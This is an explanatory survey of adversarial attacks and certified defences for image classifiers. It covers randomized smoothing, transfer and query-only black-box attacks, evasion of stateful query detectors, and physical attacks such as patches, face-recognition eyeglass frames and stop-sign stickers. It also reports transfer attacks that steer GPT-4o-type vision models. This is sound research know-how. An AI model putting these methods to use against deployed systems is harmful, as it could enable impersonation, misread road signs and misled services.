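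Randomised smoothing adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of a picture, runs an ordinary classifier on each copy and returns the most common label. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, and the classifier gives that label with a probability of at least p, where p is above one half. The vote then has the same winner for every image within an L2 distance of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28, so noise of 0.5 gives a certified radius of 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

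To prove this, Cohen and colleagues identified the worst possible classifier among those that label 90% of the noisy copies correctly. It has a straight decision boundary at right angles to the attacker's perturbation. The noisy copies form a round cloud, and the boundary must be 0.64 from the centre for 90% of the cloud to lie on the correct side. A perturbation of length 0.5 moves the centre to within 0.14 of the boundary, and the correct label still wins 61% of the vote. At 0.64 the vote is tied. Every other classifier that labels 90% of the copies correctly does at least as well. Since the proof assumes nothing about the classifier, it works for a network of any size. They also proved that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from the voting probabilities alone.

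In a photograph of 150,528 values, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 has an L2 length of about 194, roughly 300 times the certified radius. The noise masks the perturbation but also makes the picture hard to recognise, so Cohen's group trained the classifier on noisy pictures.

Nobody can calculate the exact probability that a deep network will give a noisy copy of an image a particular label, so "Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing" estimates it by sampling. The paper uses 100 noisy copies to pick the label and another 100,000 to compute a lower bound on its probability, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. The number of samples also limits the radius. If all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound is about 0.99993 and the radius is 3.8σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With 10,000 copies, the radius is at most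 3.2σ.

### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

The main improvement since 2019 has come from removing the noise before classifying the picture. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, put a publicly available diffusion model in front of a publicly available classifier without training either. They removed the noise in a single step, which was faster than the usual many small steps and also more accurate, probably because each small step adds a little new noise and destroys information. Diffusion purifiers, which use the same components without a certificate, later failed under better attacks, whereas a smoothed classifier's certified accuracy does not depend on the quality of the attack.

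Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, then addressed the denoiser's mistakes by searching for noise that the diffusion model removes badly and training the classifier on the resulting images. The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet at five L2 radii.

| Method | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
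| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

The last row comes from only 100 test images, so a figure of 64% has a margin of error of about nine points. The earlier rows come from 500 and 1,000 images.

No single classifier achieves all the figures in a row, because each figure uses the noise level that works best at that radius. Certifying large radii requires heavy noise, which makes pictures harder to recognise and lowers certified accuracy at small radii. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, choose the noise level separately for each picture. An attacker might try to change that choice, so they make it with a second smoothed network and use the smaller of the two certified radii. They also had a computer check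 their proofs in the language Lean.

On CIFAR-10, this method beat an earlier adaptive-noise method at most radii. The ImageNet results are less convincing. At radii of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, Sun and colleagues certified 60.6%, 48.0% and 33.6% of pictures with the adaptive method. When they tested the 2022 method with noise fixed at 0.5, it certified 64.4%, 52.4% and 34.8%. At a radius of 2, the fixed-noise method certified no pictures, while the adaptive method certified 17.0%.

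The main alternative in 2026 uses 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output never changes by more than their input does, and needs no random sampling. If a two-class network of this kind labels pictures by the sign of its score, and a picture scores 0.3, no perturbation shorter than 0.3 can change the label. The bound for a deep network is the product of the largest stretch of each layer, so twenty layers that each stretch by 1.5 could together stretch a perturbation more than 3,000 times. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) therefore builds layers from orthogonal matrices, which rotate their input without stretching it.

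This let Hu and colleagues train networks with up to two billion weights. One certified 41.2% of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), and another certified 22.4% at a radius of 1, the best results so far for this type of network. Smoothing with a diffusion model certified well over twice as many pictures at a radius of 1 in 2022, but Hu and colleagues' method needs only one run of the network per certificate, and each certificate holds with certainty.

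### Computing time and small radii

Cohen's group needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture using 100,000 noisy copies. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time needed to certify all 50,000 validation pictures at more than 1,500 GPU-hours. Getting a label without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the vote was too close to call on 12% of pictures. An attacker can also use a perturbation just inside the certified radius to make the vote so close that the system gives no answer.

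Researchers have tried to avoid most of the sampling, usually by accepting a weaker guarantee. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the outcome of the vote and calibrates its errors on other pictures. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) offers certificates that take little compute, but their guarantees are "marginal", meaning they hold on average over many pictures instead of for each one. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times as fast, but it treats the network as linear near each picture, so its certificates seem to depend on how accurate that approximation is.

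The certified radii are small. According to Cohen's group, a perturbation of L2 length 1 could change one pixel by 255 grey levels, 100 pixels by 25 or 1,000 pixels by 8. The usual L-infinity budget for ImageNet, 4/255, allows L2 lengths of up to 6.1, about twice the largest radius in the table. But the Carlini-Wagner attack fooled an undefended ImageNet network with perturbations of average length 0.32, so a radius of 1 rules out many attacks that would otherwise work.

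### The Shadow Attack

Anyone can run the certification procedure on a new picture, so *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) goes too far in objecting that certificates can cover only pictures from the test set. However, the procedure cannot establish whether the certified label is correct.

Anyone can run the certification procedure on a new picture, but it cannot establish whether the certified label is correct.

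In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) exploited this gap with the Shadow Attack, which looks for a picture that gets both a wrong label and a large certified radius. The attack penalises three things that people tend to notice: large average changes in a colour, abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, and different changes to red, green and blue. It places no limit on the L2 length of the perturbation, which is usually a smooth pattern of lighter and darker areas, like a shadow. To make a wrong label win the vote, the attack lowers the loss for that label averaged over 400 noisy copies of the picture. In one example, a smoothed ImageNet classifier labelled an altered picture of a black swan "hook", with a large certified radius.

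On CIFAR-10, the attack images had a larger average certified radius than ordinary pictures at all four noise levels (0.65 against 0.47 with noise of 0.5). On ImageNet, this was true only at the lightest noise, and barely (0.31 against 0.30), although Ghiasi and colleagues wrote that their images got larger radii on average across the models and noise levels they tested. With noise of 0.5, the ImageNet attack images averaged 0.38 and ordinary pictures 0.61, though the group tried only ten target labels on ImageNet to save time.

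The attack also worked on networks trained with interval bounds. At a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the larger networks certified a wrong label for about 33% of attack images and the correct label for only 29% of ordinary images.

None of this contradicts the theorem, as Ghiasi's group acknowledged. The certificate for an attack image guarantees that every image within its radius gets the same label, so the original image, which has a different label, must lie outside that radius. If the original has a certified radius of 0.47 and the attack image has one of 0.65, the two regions cannot overlap, so the perturbation must be at least 1.12 long.

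A perturbation with a large L2 norm can still be hard to notice. Darkening every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by ten grey levels gives an L2 distance of about 2.2, but the picture looks almost the same. A large certified radius is therefore no evidence that the label is correct or that nobody has tampered with the picture.

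## Attacks without access to the model

Nearly all the attacks described so far need the model's weights to compute a gradient. A company that sells image recognition usually keeps the weights on its own servers and returns only labels, perhaps with scores. An attacker can still make adversarial images on another network and hope that they transfer to the company's model, or send the model altered pictures and learn from its answers. The attacker can even prepare a single perturbation in advance that works on most pictures.

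### Transfer between networks

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves and trained small networks on each. They altered test digits until one network misclassified all of them, then tested the other networks on the altered digits. The table gives the error rates. The distortion is the root-mean-square change per pixel.

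| Distortion | Different design, same half | Same design, other half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.062 (just enough to fool the first network) | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| 0.1 (the same changes, enlarged) | 98% | 43% |
| 0.1 (random noise) | 2.8% | 2.7% |

These networks misread about 2% of clean digits, so the smallest perturbations hardly transferred between the two halves. Larger perturbations transferred much better, and most later transfer attacks use the whole perturbation budget instead of looking for the smallest change. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that between a few percent and almost 100% of adversarial images transfer, depending on the two models and the data.

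### A surrogate trained on the target's answers

An attacker may have no large set of labelled pictures for training a surrogate model. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, got the labels from the target itself:

1. Collect a few pictures of the right kind, such as ten examples of each digit.
2. Ask the target to label them.
3. Train the surrogate on the pictures and labels.
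4. Make a new picture from each existing one by taking a sign step along the surrogate's gradient for the label the target gave.
5. Add the new pictures to the set and return to step 2.

In step 4, the attacker looks for pictures where the surrogate's output changes quickly, since those reveal most about the target's decision boundary. Querying the target with random noise did not work. The set doubles each round, so 100 pictures become 6,400 after six rounds. To save queries, the group let the set double three times and then added only 400 pictures per round, for a total of 2,000.

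"Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning" tested surrogate-based attacks on digit classifiers trained for the study through online services run by MetaMind, Amazon and Google, without knowledge of how the services built them. With 800 queries and a simple logistic regression surrogate, FGSM images fooled Amazon's model 96.2% of the time and Google's 88.9%. With 2,000 queries and some refinements, the rate for Google rose to 97.7%. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 77 grey levels out of 255, which is easy to see. None of the three models was a product anyone relied on.

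The surrogate did not need to be accurate. For one attack on MetaMind, the group drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad and used them as the starting set. The surrogate trained from them classified only 67.0% of MNIST test digits correctly, but the target misclassified 78.7% of the adversarial images made with it. The method also works on targets without gradients, such as decision trees.

Surrogates also exposed gradient masking. The group trained an MNIST network on FGSM images with a budget of 0.15 and attacked it with a budget of 0.3. FGSM images computed on the network itself fooled it 10.1% of the time, while images computed on a surrogate fooled it 38.5% of the time. When the group trained with a budget of 0.3, the surrogate's success rate fell to 1.3%. However, they tested only FGSM, so the result is little evidence of how the network would handle stronger attacks.

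### Momentum, random resizing and ensembles

The basic iterative method almost always fools the network used to compute its images, but those images transfer to other networks less well than FGSM's. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, compared this to overfitting. Many small steps can move an image into a region that only one network misclassifies, in the same way that long training can fit a network to quirks of its training data.

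Their remedy was to add up the gradients from all the steps:

mₖ₊₁ = μ · mₖ + gₖ / ‖gₖ‖₁

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(mₖ₊₁))

Here gₖ is the loss gradient at the current image, and ‖gₖ‖₁ is the sum of its absolute values. Dividing by this sum stops a step with a large gradient from dominating. The constant μ sets how much of the previous running total to keep, and a value of about 1, which keeps all of it, worked best. If the scaled gradient for one pixel is 3, −1, −1 and 3 in four successive steps, the basic method moves the pixel up, down, down and up, so it ends where it started. The running totals are 3, 2, 1 and 4, so momentum moves it up every time.

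Dong and colleagues found that successive steps pointed in more similar directions with momentum. They also noted that steps in more consistent directions produce a perturbation with a larger L2 norm, which may account for part of the improvement.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, borrowed a different remedy for overfitting from network training, where images are randomly altered. Before computing each gradient, their attack, with probability 0.5, enlarges the 299-by-299 image to a random size below 330 and pads it with zeros to 330 by 330. The attack therefore has to work at many sizes and positions. The table shows how often images made on Inception v3, with changes of at most 15 grey levels, fooled that network and three others.

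| Attack | Inception v3 (white-box) | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 | Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 64.6% | 23.5% | 21.7% | 3.6% |
| Basic iterative method | 99.9% | 14.8% | 8.9% | 1.5% |
| With random resizing | 99.9% | 35.5% | 21.4% | 2.8% |
| With momentum | 99.9% | 36.6% | 27.5% | 4.7% |
| With both | 99.9% | 63.9% | 47.9% | 7.0% |

An attacker can also use several surrogates at once. Dong and colleagues averaged the surrogates' logits and attacked the average. With three surrogates, images made with momentum fooled Inception v3, which was not one of the three, 87.9% of the time. Averaging the probabilities gave 83.3%, and averaging the losses 81.9%. Xie and colleagues used six surrogates with momentum and resizing, and raised the success rate against the adversarially trained network in the last column to 39.4%. Two of the six were themselves adversarially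 trained, which probably helped.

Dong's group won both attack contests in a 2017 competition at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Xie and colleagues later reported that their attack, which used random resizing, had an average success rate of 73.0% against six models from that competition, compared with 66.4% for the winning method. But three of the six were also among the surrogates used to craft the attacks, so the test was partly white-box. On the three defences that were not surrogates, the averages were 51.4% for Xie's attack and 35.7% for the winning method, a wider gap than across all six models. The gap was widest against a defence that itself relied on random resizing and padding.

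Momentum is still a common starting point for new attacks. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) lists momentum among the standard attacks it builds on.

### Why a chosen label rarely transfers

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) attacked five ImageNet networks with perturbations that changed pixel values by about 23 grey levels on average. Images made to cause any wrong label on one network also fooled another 61% to 95% of the time. When the images were made to produce a particular label, the second network gave that label at most 4% of the time.

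To find out why, they mapped the labels that each network gave to altered versions of a photograph of an anemone fish. Each map covered a plane through the space of images, with one network's gradient as one axis and a random direction as the other. The correctly labelled region had much the same outline in all five maps. An image altered enough to leave this region for one network therefore tends to leave it for the others, and an untargeted attack only has to cause a wrong label. Further out, the maps differed, even between networks of the same family. None contained more than 21 of the 1,000 labels, so a single straight step would almost never reach a chosen label.

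The gradients of different networks were almost perpendicular to each other. This fits poorly with the linear explanation, in which adversarial images transfer because networks learn similar weights. Networks can apparently have similar decision boundaries even when their gradients point in different directions.

Attacking four networks together made targeted transfer possible for the first time. A fifth network, not used in the attack, gave the chosen label 38% to 46% of the time when it was a ResNet and the four surrogates included two other ResNets. The rate was 24% for VGG-16 and 11% for GoogLeNet. These perturbations were larger, at about 30 grey levels.

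Liu and colleagues also sent images to Clarifai.com, a commercial service whose model, training pictures and list of labels they did not know. Of 100 targeted images made using four networks, 76% got labels unrelated to the original picture, and 18% got labels close to the target. In one case, the target for a picture of rose hips was "stupa", a Buddhist shrine, and the service returned "Buddha", "gold" and "temple". With a single surrogate network, only 2% came close to the target. The researchers judged the matches themselves.

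### Do networks share fragile features?

An influential explanation of transfer holds that adversarial perturbations contain patterns that really do help to classify pictures. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

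average of y · f(x) > 0

so that it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is non-robust if an attacker who can alter every picture within the budget can make this average negative. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, whether or not people can see it. If two networks learn the same non-robust features from similar data, a perturbation that changes those features will fool both.

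To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which only non-robust features should help a network classify images correctly. They took a picture of, say, a dog, perturbed it slightly until an ordinary network labelled it "cat", and stored it with that label, which looks wrong to a person. In one version they chose each target label at random, and in another they used a fixed rule, such as relabelling every dog as a cat. They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on clean, correctly labelled ones.

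| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed pictures, labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most striking, because a network that had learned to recognise dogs by their visible features would have called every clean dog a cat and had zero accuracy.

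The group also trained five network designs on perturbed pictures made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial images most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these pictures. This fits the theory, although five designs are a small sample.

The paper drew several objections. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that perturbations also carry faint traces of robust features, which could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy with random labels. These traces do not explain the fixed-rule results well, because the visible features there point strongly to the wrong answer. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network on unperturbed pictures that were all mislabelled, and it still did well on the original test set. Wallace sees the relabelling experiment as a special case of learning from another model's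 errors. If so, the new network may partly be copying what the old one had learned, which would make the experiment weaker evidence about features in the data.

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) made adversarial images that did not transfer to other networks, and a network trained on them learned nothing useful about clean images. Some adversarial images therefore exploit quirks of a single network. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that non-robust features are enough to make networks vulnerable.

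In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments on CIFAR-10. The new network reached 62.0% accuracy with ordinary perturbations and random labels, but only 11.3%, barely above guessing, with perturbations designed not to transfer. After a random mixture of flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, about 86% of the images that did not transfer returned to their correct label, while 95% of ordinary attack images kept the wrong one. This may be why random resizing helps an attacker, since it steers the search away from perturbations that work only at one size and position.

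Crawford and colleagues then measured how much each successful attack image changed the outputs of four other networks of the same design. About 40% of the images hardly affected the other networks at a budget of 3/255, compared with only 0.2% at the usual budget of 8/255. On this evidence, the features account describes most adversarial images at the usual budget, and accidents of a single network matter mainly at smaller budgets. The measure cannot show that shared features cause transfer, because it uses transfer to detect them, but the training experiment does not have this problem.

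### Estimating a gradient from scores

An attacker who can see the target's scores can do without a surrogate. *ZOO* (2017), by Pin-Yu Chen and colleagues, estimated the gradient one pixel value at a time:

slope ≈ (F(x + h) − F(x − h)) / 2h

where F is a loss computed from the scores, and h is a tiny change to one value. Suppose F is the correct label's lead over its nearest rival. If raising a pixel value by 0.01 gives a lead of 2.013 and lowering it by 0.01 gives 1.987, the slope is 0.026 / 0.02 = 1.3, so the attacker should darken that pixel.

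Estimating the slope for each colour value takes two queries, so a full gradient for a 299-by-299 colour picture would take more than half a million. ZOO instead updated 128 randomly chosen values at a time. In its untargeted ImageNet test, it did this up to 1,500 times per picture, using up to 384,000 queries.

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), by Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, changed all the pixels at once. Their method comes from evolution strategies, which improve a solution by trying random variations of it. The attacker draws m random patterns u₁ to uₘ, each as large as the picture, and computes

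gradient ≈ (1 / 2σm) · Σⱼ (F(x + σuⱼ) − F(x − σuⱼ)) · uⱼ

The constant σ keeps the variations small. Patterns that raise F sharply get a large positive weight, patterns that lower it get a negative weight, and the weighted average points roughly along the gradient. The estimate is noisy, but about 50 queries are enough for a useful sign step. With a perturbation limit of 0.05, targeted attacks on an ImageNet network succeeded 99.2% of the time and took a median of 11,550 queries.

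In 2019, Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced Square Attack, which does not use the gradient and later became part of AutoAttack. It first adds vertical stripes to the picture, changing every value by the full budget in one direction or the other. It then picks a random square, shifts each colour inside it to one end of the budget, and keeps the change only if the correct label's lead shrinks. The squares get smaller as the search continues. With a budget of 0.05, untargeted attacks on Inception v3 took a median of 24 queries and an average of 197. On a VGG-16 network the median was one, so the stripes alone were usually enough.

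Differences in the task explain part of the fall from 384,000 queries to 24, but the improvement is still very large. ZOO was also designed to keep the L2 distance small, while Square Attack could use its whole L-infinity budget, and the 2018 attack had to reach a chosen label.

### Attacks that see only the label

If the target returns only a label, a small change to the picture usually leaves that label unchanged, so the attacker has no slope to measure. The Boundary Attack, which Wieland Brendel and colleagues published in 2017, instead starts from a picture that the model already misreads, such as random noise. It takes a small random step that keeps the distance to the original photograph the same, then a small step towards the photograph. If the label is still wrong, it keeps the move; otherwise it tries another. The picture gradually comes to resemble the photograph while the label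 stays wrong. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, this took about 1.2 million queries.

HopSkipJump (2019), by Jianbo Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, reduced the number of queries by estimating a direction from the labels:

1. Find the decision boundary on the line between the photograph and a misread picture by repeatedly testing the midpoint. Ten queries narrow the position to about a thousandth of the distance.
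2. Add many small random patterns to the picture at the boundary. Give a pattern +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right.
3. Average the patterns with these weights. The result points roughly away from the correct class.
4. Take a step in that direction and return to step 1.

The labels are informative near the decision boundary because about half the patterns change them. With a limit of 25,000 queries per picture, the attack found much smaller perturbations than the Boundary Attack.

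### One perturbation for most pictures

In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for a single perturbation that would change a network's label for most pictures. Their algorithm starts with a perturbation v of zero and goes through a set of training pictures. If adding v already changes a picture's label, the algorithm moves on to the next picture. Otherwise, it uses DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that takes the picture across the decision boundary, adds that change to v, and projects v back to within the allowed size. It repeats this process over the whole set until v changes enough of the labels.

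The perturbations, limited to 10 grey levels (about 4% of the size of a typical image), changed the labels of 78% to 94% of new pictures on six ImageNet networks. On GoogLeNet, a perturbation computed from only 2,000 training pictures, two per class, changed about half of the labels.

The group attributed this to the shape of the decision boundaries. The shortest paths out of the correct region point in similar directions for many photographs, so one perturbation can move several photographs out of their correct regions.

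Universal perturbations also transfer between networks. One computed on VGG-19 changed at least 53% of labels on each of the other five networks tested. An attacker can therefore compute the perturbation once on a surrogate and add it to any picture without querying the target. Liu and colleagues note that the study tested only untargeted transfer.

### Deployed systems and limits on queries

Transfer attacks have become much better at making commercial systems give an answer the attacker chose. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), Zhaoyi Li and colleagues attacked OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1, which can describe pictures in words. They altered a picture until random crops of it had features similar to those of a different, target picture, according to several openly available vision models. More than 90% of the attacks made the systems describe the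 target's content. The method is close to those of 2016 to 2018, using an ensemble of surrogates but with random cropping in place of resizing. OpenAI has since released newer models, which these figures don't cover.

Query attacks are easier for a provider to notice. Papernot and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that paid services limit the number of queries and might detect an attacker who sends too many, but that attackers could spread their queries over several accounts. Later defences check for similarity instead of volume, because a query attack sends thousands of nearly identical pictures. They store a compact fingerprint of every picture and reject new ones that closely resemble earlier ones.

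*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (2023), by Ryan Feng and colleagues, broke several of these defences. Their attacks used each rejection to adjust the size of their steps until the queries were different enough to get through. This raised success rates from almost zero to almost 100% on several data sets. A provider can still make query attacks slower and more expensive, but a transfer attack may need to send only one picture, so such a defence would have no earlier queries to compare it with.

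## Attacks with printed patterns and physical objects

The attacks described so far give the network exact pixel values. When a network gets its images from a camera, an attacker can change only what the camera sees, and printing, lighting, distance and angle all alter the pixels further. In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues tested how many adversarial images still fool a network after such changes. They printed altered ImageNet photographs on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone from roughly straight in front, and gave the cropped photos to Inception v3, the network the images were made to fool.

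The table shows what share of the images that fooled the network as files still fooled it as photographs. Budgets are in grey levels. For the last column, the group picked images that the network had misclassified with at least 80% confidence.

| Attack | Budget 2, random images | Budget 16, random images | Budget 16, confident mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.9% | 87.5% | 94.9% |
| Basic iterative method | 28.3% | 59.6% | 40.0% |
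| Iterative least-likely-class method | 17.9% | 27.8% | 12.5% |

FGSM's coarse perturbations were the most likely to keep working after the images were photographed. With the iterative attacks, images that the network had misclassified with high confidence still fooled it less often than randomly chosen ones, probably because the high confidence depended on fine adjustments that the camera did not reproduce. The figures slightly overstate the attacks' success, since photographing also made the network misread some clean pictures (18% of them in the batch behind the 94.9% figure).

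Printing errors are much larger than the perturbations in many digital attacks. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) fooled a face-recognition network by changing each pixel of a face by an average of 1.7 levels out of 255. Printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 levels.

Faint perturbations can still work after printing if the attacker includes the printer and camera in the search for them. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) describes an attack that computes the loss from real photographs of the printout, but the gradient as if printing had left the pixels unchanged. With perturbations limited to between 2 and 16 grey levels, the attack often reduced accuracy to zero, while ordinary FGSM and PGD images lost their effect when printed. The test used only six pictures.

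### Averaging over random views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, looked for a single image that would fool a network from many viewpoints. Write x for the original image, x′ for the altered one and t for a random change of view, such as a rotation. Their method, expectation over transformation, solves this problem:

maximise the average over t of [ log p(target | t(x′)) − λ · distance(t(x′), t(x)) ]

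The first term rewards a high probability for the target label. The second term, weighted by λ, keeps the altered image close to the original as the camera would see them. The group measured this distance in a colour space designed to match human perception.

Nobody can compute the average over every possible view, so at each step the attack draws a random sample of views, computes the gradient for each and averages them. Suppose brightening pixel A changes the objective at rates of 3, −3, 3 and −3 in four views, while brightening pixel B changes it at a rate of 1 in all four. An attacker using only the first view would concentrate on A, but the averages are 0 for A and 1 for B. Researchers later used the same averaging to break several randomised defences.

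For flat pictures, the random views included rotations of up to 22.5 degrees, changes in scale and brightness, and noise. The group altered 1,000 ImageNet pictures, each to match a random target label, and Inception v3 gave the target label in 96.4% of new random views.

With a solid object, the attacker can choose only its texture, meaning the colours on its surface. For a given pose, each pixel in the image is a weighted sum of texture colours plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to compute. The attack recalculates the weights for every new pose. In simulation, across 200 combinations of object and target label, the classifier assigned the target label in 83.4% of views.

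Athalye and colleagues then 3D-printed two of the objects, a turtle and a baseball, after adding random lighting and colour errors to the simulated views. They took 100 photographs of each while moving around it. The network labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16 and labelled it correctly in 2. It labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59, gave it another wrong label in 31 and labelled it correctly in 10. The network always labelled unaltered prints correctly.

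Robustness to a wider range of views generally requires a larger perturbation. Some of the altered objects looked odd, though people could still recognise them.

### The adversarial patch

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, gave up on hiding the change. They designed a conspicuous sticker that an attacker can put anywhere in a scene. If A(p, x, l, t) is picture x with patch p pasted at location l after a rotation or change of size t, the problem is:

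maximise over p the average over x, l and t of log p(target | A(p, x, l, t))

Because the average also covers many background pictures, the attacker does not need to know the scene in advance. One person could publish a patch for others to print. The patch's colours can take any value, so its area is the main limit on the attack.

In the best-known demonstration, the network VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When Brown and colleagues put a printed patch beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. A picture of a real toaster was much less effective than the patch. The group suggested that a classifier, which has to choose one label for a whole scene, learns to pick the most prominent item, and that the patch is more prominent to the network than any real object.

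They computed this patch using five networks, including VGG16. On a third-party phone app, it had some effect only when it filled a large part of the image. They had not adjusted its colours for printing, which may partly explain the weak effect.

### Eyeglass frames

Sharif's group had already dealt with printing in their attack on face recognition. They changed only the colours of a pair of thick-rimmed glasses, which covered about 6.5% of the picture. If X is a set of photographs of the wearer, r is the colouring and t is the person the wearer wants to impersonate, the attack solves:

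minimise [ sum over x in X of loss(x + r, t) ] + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r)

Using several photographs makes the colouring work across different poses and expressions. The program also shifted and tilted the frames slightly at every step, the way they might move on a real face. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ weight the other two terms.

TV, or total variation, measures how sharply neighbouring pixels differ. For each pixel it adds

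√( (difference from the pixel below)² + (difference from the pixel to the right)² )

Cameras capture abrupt differences poorly, so a smooth colouring survives better and also looks more natural.

The non-printability score (NPS) multiplies together each pixel's distances from 30 colours the printer can produce, then sums the products over all pixels. Suppose a printer could produce only the grey values 0.1 and 0.9. A pixel of 0.5 would score 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and a pixel of 0.85 would score 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.0375. A pixel that matches any printable colour scores zero.

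Printing a pair of eyeglass frames cost about 22 cents. Three of the researchers wore the frames at a fixed distance from a camera, in a room without outside windows. The table shows how often the networks failed to recognise the wearers, and how often other frames made the networks identify them as a randomly chosen person.

| Wearer | People the network knew | Avoided recognition | Impersonated the target | Impersonated, with a minimum confidence |
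|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100% | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| A | 143 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 10 | 97.2% | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| B | 143 | 100% | 16.2% | 0% |
| C | 10 | 80.0% | 16.1% | 0% |
| C | 143 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Wearers reliably avoided recognition, but their success at impersonation depended heavily on the target. Against the smaller network, wearer C needed larger frames that covered 10% of the picture. The group suspected that the network associated glasses with C, the only one of the three who wore them in the training pictures. Akhtar and colleagues list later attacks on face recognition that use hats and patches.

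### Stop signs and the moving car

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that a car is protected from altered signs because it sees each sign from many distances as it approaches. They altered pictures of stop signs with FGSM, the basic iterative method and the 2013 attack, printed them on ordinary paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. They then ran YOLO, an object detector, which finds and labels the objects in a scene.

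At 0.5 metres, YOLO found 65% of the clean signs but only 29% of those altered with the iterative method. At 1.5 metres, it found 28% of the clean signs and 27% of the altered ones, so the perturbation had almost no effect. Lu and colleagues concluded that a car would read the sign correctly in most frames of its video.

The experiment was a weak test at the longer distance because YOLO missed most of the clean signs there too. The group's FGSM attack on a separate sign classifier also contradicted the conclusion, since it became more effective with distance, reducing recognition from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres. The group had not designed any of the perturbations to work at several distances, and asked whether anyone could design one that did.

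Athalye's turtle was a partial answer. It worked from many angles, but the simulated camera distance varied by only a fifth, whereas Lu and colleagues had tripled theirs. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, answered more directly by using photographs of real signs at different distances, angles and light levels, together with artificial variations. Their attack solves:

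minimise λ · ‖M · r‖ + NPS(r) + average over i of loss(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · r), t)

Here xᵢ is one of the photographs, and Tᵢ tilts and resizes the perturbation to match the sign in it. The mask M is 1 where the stickers go and 0 elsewhere, since an attacker can alter the sign but not the street behind it. To choose where to put the stickers, the group first ran the attack over the whole sign with a penalty that favours few changes, which showed where the classifier was most vulnerable. They then designed black and white stickers that looked like graffiti or abstract art to cover those areas.

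They tested two classifiers, one trained on US signs and the other on German signs with US stop signs added. The table shows how often each one misclassified a stop sign as the chosen speed limit sign.

| Change to the sign | Classifier | Fixed positions | Drive-by video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | US | 100% | 100% |
| Abstract stickers | US | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |
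| Graffiti stickers | US | 66.7% | not tested |

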